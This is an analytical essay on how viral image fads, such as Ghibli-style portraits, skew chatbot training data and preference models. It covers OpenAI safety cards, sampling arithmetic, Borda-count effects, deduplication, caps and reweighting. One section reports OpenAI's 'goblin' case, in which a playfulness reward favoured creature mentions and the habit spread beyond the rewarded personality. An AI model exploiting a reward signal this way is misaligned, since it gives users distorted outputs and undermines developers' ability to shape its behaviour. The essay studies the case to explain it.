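The newer card also gives less information about people in photographs. It has no separate results for real people or for minors, although OpenAI says it runs several evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors". Unlike the GPT-4o card, it doesn't report how often the system refuses acceptable requests, such as editing a holiday photograph.

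OpenAI's Images 2.5 card finally gives results by category, but it puts compromising pictures of real people under "other", along with religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards. For sexual content, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 2.07 percent with Images 2.0 to 0.52 percent with the better of the two new models. Those percentages fit a drop from four failures to one in a test of 193 requests. OpenAI acknowledges that none of the differences in unsafe pictures is statistically significant.

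The change in the safeguards is more meaningful than the change in the scores. OpenAI now checks an uploaded photograph and the request together for signs of a malicious edit. A photograph of a colleague is harmless on its own, and a request to change someone's clothes may be too, but together they can be abusive. The company also says that it has "evaluated how harms manifest in production", meaning in real use, and that it now judges the system more by whether harmful pictures result. This is the best documented case of image use changing OpenAI's tests, though OpenAI doesn't link the change to Grok or any one fad in the card.

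OpenAI has continued to publish on these risks. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for Images 2.6 and another for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. Arena now scores image editors separately on different kinds of request.

### Distraction or useful feedback

The fads may have distracted OpenAI from less visible work. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reported that Altman admitted in 2026 to "missteps" in product direction and said the company had fallen behind in pretraining research. By then, OpenAI was winding down Sora and other side projects. Anthropic, which had stayed out of image and video generation, had a reported annualised revenue of over $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. Simo had told employees that Anthropic's progress should be a wake-up call, according to the Israeli business site CTech.

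Portraits are unlikely to explain much of that gap. OpenAI was also working on video, devices, advertising and shopping, and current and former employees blamed the "do-it-all" strategy as a whole for internal confusion. OpenAI still pursued business users after the code red. Executives hoped GPT-5.2 would appeal especially to programmers and companies, and released it over the objections of some employees who wanted more time to improve it. Fortune (2025) reported that on stage that week, Lightcap emphasised faster improvement in the models' "focus areas".

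It was also reasonable for OpenAI to build a better image generator, since people were still making pictures long after the Ghibli fad had passed. Companies have even more reason to learn from real use when they design safety tests, because they can't properly test how a model handles uploaded photographs using only text.

The weakness of this approach is that the most visible harms get the most attention. Sexualised pictures on X caused an outcry because anyone could see them. A portrait that gives someone slightly lighter skin or a narrower nose probably won't, and the person may even like it. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for bias before the Ghibli wave, but used text prompts such as "a doctor". In the resulting pictures, 79 percent of the people were men and 67 percent were white. Because those prompts don't describe real people, they can't show whether the generator changes a real person's features.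 The safety table for Images 2.5 has no category for such changes either.

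## How far a burst can shift a dataset, and how to correct it

AI companies don't publish enough about their sampling for outsiders to measure how far a fad has shifted a training set. But the shift depends on only a few quantities, and trying plausible values for them shows which datasets a fad could dominate.

### One month in a year of requests

Suppose image requests have a baseline share of *p₀*. A burst lasts *d* days, raises their share to *p₁* and multiplies daily traffic by *v*. If a company samples evenly from everything it received over *T* days, the share of image requests in its sample is

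[(T − d)p₀ + dvp₁] / [(T − d) + dv].

In an invented example, a burst lasts 28 days, raises image requests from 2 to 12 percent of all requests, and increases traffic by a fifth. If an ordinary day's traffic is one unit, the year has 10.77 units of image requests out of 370.6 units in total. The pooled share is therefore about 2.9 percent, a modest change for a general chatbot. A company that sampled only during the burst would get 12 percent.

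Some companies use recent data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model went through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, or about one every six weeks. With each update, the team rebuilt one of the model's training sets from the latest user traffic. If a company sampled from a six-week window that included the whole invented burst, image requests would make up 9 percent of the data.

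A fad also makes up a larger share of more specialised datasets. The table uses the same burst and two invented assumptions: every fad request edits an uploaded photograph, and only a quarter of ordinary image requests do.

| Sampling window | Image requests among all requests | The fad among image requests | The fad among photo edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst only (28 days) | 12% | 83% | 95% |
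| Six weeks | 9% | 78% | 93% |
| 90 days | 5.5% | 64% | 88% |
| One year | 2.9% | 31% | 64% |

Over the full year, the fad accounts for less than 1 percent of all requests but nearly two-thirds of the photo edits. A team training an image editor would collect the photo edits and ignore most of the rest. If image requests had started at 8 percent, closer to their level in 2026, the same fad would supply 31 percent of the year's photo edits.

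The Ghibli wave is more complicated because ChatGPT's multimedia share settled at about 7 percent afterwards instead of returning to its old 2 percent. OpenAI's monthly figures don't show the peak in between, so we assume 12 percent for 28 days. For *v*, we use 1.33, the growth in weekly app users over the first two weeks according to Sensor Tower, Pandey's firm.

If multimedia's share stayed at 2 percent until the launch and settled at 7 percent after the spike, it would average 3.9 percent from July 2024 to June 2025. If it had gone straight from 2 to 7 percent, the average would be 3.4 percent. The lasting change added 1.4 points and the spike only 0.5. (This ignores ChatGPT's rapid growth that year, which gives the later months more weight.) A company that cut image requests back to 2 percent to remove the Ghibli portraits would also have erased a real change in what people wanted.

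### How newcomers can flip a majority

The majority preference in a dataset can flip during a fad even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose people choose between a faithful portrait and a flattering one, and that regular users pick the flattering one 40 percent of the time while newcomers pick it 80 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones. If newcomers are a share *x* of the raters, the flattering portrait wins 0.4 + 0.4*x* of the comparisons.

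The option newcomers prefer wins 44 percent of comparisons when they are 10 percent of raters and 60 percent when a fad raises them to half. It wins a majority once newcomers exceed 25 percent of raters.

The Bradley-Terry formula converts a winning share *p* into a reward gap of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If the flattering portrait wins 44 percent of comparisons, it scores 0.24 points below the faithful one, and if it wins 60 percent, it scores 0.41 points above. Training pushes the generator towards whichever kind scores higher, so the composition shift reverses the direction of training. Regular users then get flattering portraits too, although most of them still prefer faithful ones.

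The reward model can't detect what happened, because the data doesn't record who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example, and the date is another, since people's preferences may depend on the month.

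When preferences depend on context hidden from a Bradley-Terry reward model, the model provably ranks options by their *Borda count*, given enough comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. This count, which corresponds to an old voting rule, is an option's average chance of beating the others. It depends on how many people prefer an option and much less on how strongly they prefer it. In one example, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot come from wealthy families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to favour answers that omit the grant, which helps the majority a little and harms poorer students a great deal. Similarly, a portrait filter that slightly lightens skin could rank highly because it mildly pleases most raters, even though it offends a minority.

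A Borda count also depends on which other options are available. Suppose raters prefer a faithful portrait to a flattering one 60 percent of the time. The faithful portrait beats a cartoon version 60 percent of the time, and the flattering one beats it 70 percent of the time. With one cartoon, the faithful portrait averages 60 percent and the flattering one 55. If the cartoon style is popular and three near-copies are added, the faithful portrait still averages 60 percent, but the flattering one rises to 64 and takes the lead, even though the raters and their tastes are the same.

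*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard method for training reward models has this weakness. The paper's alternative gives less weight to options that closely resemble others, so adding a near-copy barely changes the scores. In a small test on language models' answers to one prompt, with language models as the raters, near-copies affected the standard method much more than the alternative. Nobody seems to have run this test on portraits.

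Their method doesn't solve the problem of the newcomers. The same paper proves that when two groups disagree, no method can reliably recover the average of their rewards from pooled choices, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose an option wins 65 percent of comparisons across two groups of equal size. If both groups choose it 65 percent of the time, the average reward gap is 0.62. If one group chooses it 99 percent of the time and the other 31 percent, the average gap is 1.9, but the pooled data are the same.

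Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which were which, and the model's predictions showed where the two goals conflicted. During a fad, an unusually wide range of scores for flattering portraits could indicate that a company's raters disagree, but the company would still have to decide which raters' preferences to follow.

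### How much a small share of the data can change a model

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. A reward signal meant to encourage playfulness had been giving higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

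OpenAI applied that reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the personality. Some of the model's own answers then became examples for further training, which reinforced the habit. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor.

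OpenAI considered whether the goblins were simply an internet trend and rejected the idea because a trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. That test wouldn't work for every fad, since a fad for portraits, for example, would be concentrated in image requests. But the case shows that a model's habit can spread well beyond the few percent of responses where a company rewarded it. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if users only sent more requests of one kind, without a reward that favoured a quirk.

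The Allen Institute's experiments for its Olmo 3 model come closer to that situation, although they changed the training mix far more than a fad is likely to change a year's general data. In one, researchers started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 from one other source at a time. Adding conversations from WildChat and a smaller collection raised the score on a test of following precise instructions from 35.7 to 48.8 and lowered the score on a programming test from 35.4 to 28.7.

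Adding more data for one kind of task doesn't always improve a model's performance on it. When the institute gave programming prompts extra weight in preference training, one programming score fell from 68.5 to 51.7. That score ranged from 38.6 to 68.5 across the mixes the institute tried, so part of the drop may be noise. *Olmo 3* concludes that the best proportions are hard to determine.

A third experiment, at an earlier stage of training, compared the final mix with one that had more web text, general questions and instructions but no maths, code or reasoning data. The maths score fell from 57.3 to 27.5, while the score for general questions stayed about the same (73.1 and 72.5). The model gained little from more of the data it already had plenty of and lost a lot from the missing data. If portraits work the same way, a fad would do harm mainly by displacing other examples in a dataset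 of fixed size, about 1 percent of them in the year-long sample above.

### Removing copies and setting caps

The simplest correction is to delete duplicates, but developers have to decide how similar two requests must be to count as copies. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) removes a WildChat conversation if at least 50 conversations share its first seven words and at least 15 share its first twelve. It also removes conversations whose entire first message appears at least 50 times. These rules would catch a pasted portrait prompt but miss the same prompt with a new opening sentence.

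Comparing requests by meaning catches more near-duplicates. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour built from WildChat, removed requests that were too close in meaning to others, leaving 368. People then reviewed these by hand, which wouldn't be feasible with millions of requests. They removed similar requests that the check had missed and some that weren't in English, leaving 322.

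Duplicates can also come from combining datasets. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* found 758,979 conversations in the larger WildChat release that were also in the first one. A developer who combined the two without checking for duplicates would count those conversations twice. Removing templates is often only a partial fix. Hicke and Tomlinson found that it shrank WildChat's late spikes by more than half but didn't eliminate them.

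A cap limits repeated material without removing all of it. Meta's process for its AI characters is the most detailed published example from a large consumer product. After filtering for privacy and safety, the team removes prompts that are very close in meaning, then samples the rest to match either actual traffic or targets chosen in advance. No character may supply more than 3 percent of the conversations. If one character had 20 percent of the traffic, the team would have to discard nearly nine-tenths of its conversations. The team also tracks language, region and what users are trying to do, and reserves at least 10 percent of the sample for the first exchange of a conversation.

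Seven of the eight versions Meta released to the public increased users' engagement. But the trials that measured this compared whole models, so they don't show whether the 3 percent cap helped. Nie and colleagues also don't report how many prompts they removed for being too similar.

A cap has to match the cause of the repetition. A limit per user works well against someone who sends thousands of similar requests. The paper that introduced the seven-word rule instead handled one such WildChat user by deleting every conversation that mentioned any of four characters from the game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, which also removed any other fans' conversations about them. But a limit per user does almost nothing against a portrait fad, in which millions of people make a few pictures each. A fad requires a limit per topic and a classifier that recognises the topic.

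Meta also reduces the problem of shifting raters by taking its main preference data from trained annotators. Nie and colleagues found users' reactions too noisy for this, even after heavy filtering. They predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used those predictions only to help select training examples. A fad could therefore change which conversations the annotators see, but it wouldn't replace the annotators with newcomers.

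Olmo's developers took a stricter approach. They sorted prompts with the topic list from the Chatterji study of ChatGPT, then removed or reduced topics that didn't suit a text model, including image requests and excessive greetings. They say this improved the model's behaviour, but they relied on an informal set of test questions and gave no score. Their filters together removed 20 percent of the WildChat prompts reused from an earlier project and 51 percent of the newer ones. The published totals don't separate image requests from other removals, such as unsafe prompts. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on users' follow-up messages, also excludes requests that involve images. A portrait fad could hardly distort either dataset, but a company that makes an image generator can't exclude image requests.

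Another option is to sample over a longer period, such as a full year, which dilutes a fad but makes the company slower to learn what people want now. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a system that suggests opening messages to chatbot users and trains on slices of data from, for example, a single week. Versions trained on newer slices made more useful suggestions but less varied ones. The comparison somewhat favours recent data, because the latest version of the company's ranking model did the scoring.

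### What reweighting costs

Reweighting keeps every example but changes how much each one counts. Each group's weight is its target share divided by its share of the collected data.

Suppose a company has 10,000 photo edits, 90 percent of them from a fad, and wants the fad to count for 20 percent. Each fad example gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, and each of the others gets 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. The *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision, is

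(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 10,000² / 64,444,

or about 1,550. The company has 10,000 examples but only about as much precision as it would get from 1,550 good ones. It could instead keep all 1,000 ordinary edits and a random 250 from the fad, which would also make the fad 20 percent of the data. Reweighting is therefore only slightly better than throwing away 8,750 examples.

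The precision is low because the company has only 1,000 ordinary edits, and they now carry 80 percent of the weight. If one of them has a wrong label, that mistake counts 36 times as much as a mistake in a fad example. (The formula is exact only for simple averages. A large model may still learn something useful about faces from the examples with low weights.)

Correcting a broader dataset reduces its effective sample size much less. In the sample taken only during the invented burst, image requests made up 12 percent of all requests. Reweighting them to 2 percent would leave an effective sample size of 91 percent of the original. In the year-long sample, it would leave more than 99 percent.

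OpenAI reweights its own usage statistics. Changes in its logging system caused its monthly samples to include too many messages from some days and too few from others, so OpenAI gives each message a weight of at most 1.5 to restore its day's true share of the month's traffic. These weights preserve a burst because they reflect actual traffic. In the invented year, giving every day equal weight instead would only reduce image requests from 2.9 to 2.8 percent.

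A company can reweight only by traits it has recorded. To restore newcomers to 10 percent of raters, it has to know which raters are newcomers. Account age could be misleading, because most of ChatGPT's additional app users in spring 2025 seem to have been returning users, whose accounts would look old. How often someone used ChatGPT in the month before the fad would be a better measure, if the company could still link it to the rating. A company that separates conversations from accounts to protect privacy may lose the information it needs to correct the sample.

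A company with perfect records would still have to choose which users its data should represent. The faithful portrait wins if newcomers count for 10 percent, but the flattering one wins if they count for half. The company could aim to represent last year's users, this month's users, everyone who might use the product, or the customers who pay most. It could also give extra weight to people whom a bad picture would hurt most. Each choice favours some people's wishes over others', and no formula can determine which is right. Even Meta's option of matching actual traffic gives the most weight to those who use the product most.

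Last year's mix of users isn't a neutral baseline either, and it goes out of date. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that people aged 35 and over in France and Czechia had increased their share of ChatGPT messages by more than 10 percentage points in a year. A company that weighted its French data to match the previous year would give those users less weight than their current share of messages.

### The case for keeping the burst

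The best argument for keeping the data from a burst is that the ordinary data already leave out many people. Chatterji and colleagues report that about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and that early adopters were disproportionately men. A fad that brings in women from Thailand or grandparents from Colombia changes the mix of users, but it may make the data more representative of the people the product could serve. Adjusting the data to match the earlier mix would restore the gaps.

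Growth seems to be broadening the range of languages people use with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that, among languages with at least a million active users in June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the fastest growth in their share of users. OpenAI doesn't attribute this to image fads, and the comparison starts in July 2023, long before the Ghibli portraits.

A fad may also add less language data than its users' countries suggest. If someone in Kazakhstan uploads a selfie and pastes an English prompt, the request contains a new face but no Kazakh. The company gets Kazakh text only if the user writes their own complaints or returns with a different request. For training an image editor, though, the new face may be the data that was missing.

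Bursts are most clearly useful for finding failures. If a generator removes hearing aids from one portrait in 5,000, a test set of 1,000 random portraits has only an 18 percent chance of containing a case. A million portraits from a fad would contain about 200 cases. The fad's portraits are useful here even if they are unrepresentative, because finding failures depends on the absolute number of cases.

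People also report failures publicly during a fad, so outside researchers can use these reports. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) builds tests from social media posts about GPT-4o's images. A language model extracts the request, any accompanying pictures, and comments from the original poster and people who replied. People tend to post results that are beautiful, funny or terrible, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common a failure is, but they can reveal failures that a company's own testers never thought to look for.

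A company can therefore use the full burst to look for problems and still give it a small weight in training. But removing duplicates first could throw away most of the evidence. If a million people pasted the same prompt and a filter kept five requests for each prompt, almost all of the 200 portraits with missing hearing aids would be gone before anyone saw them.
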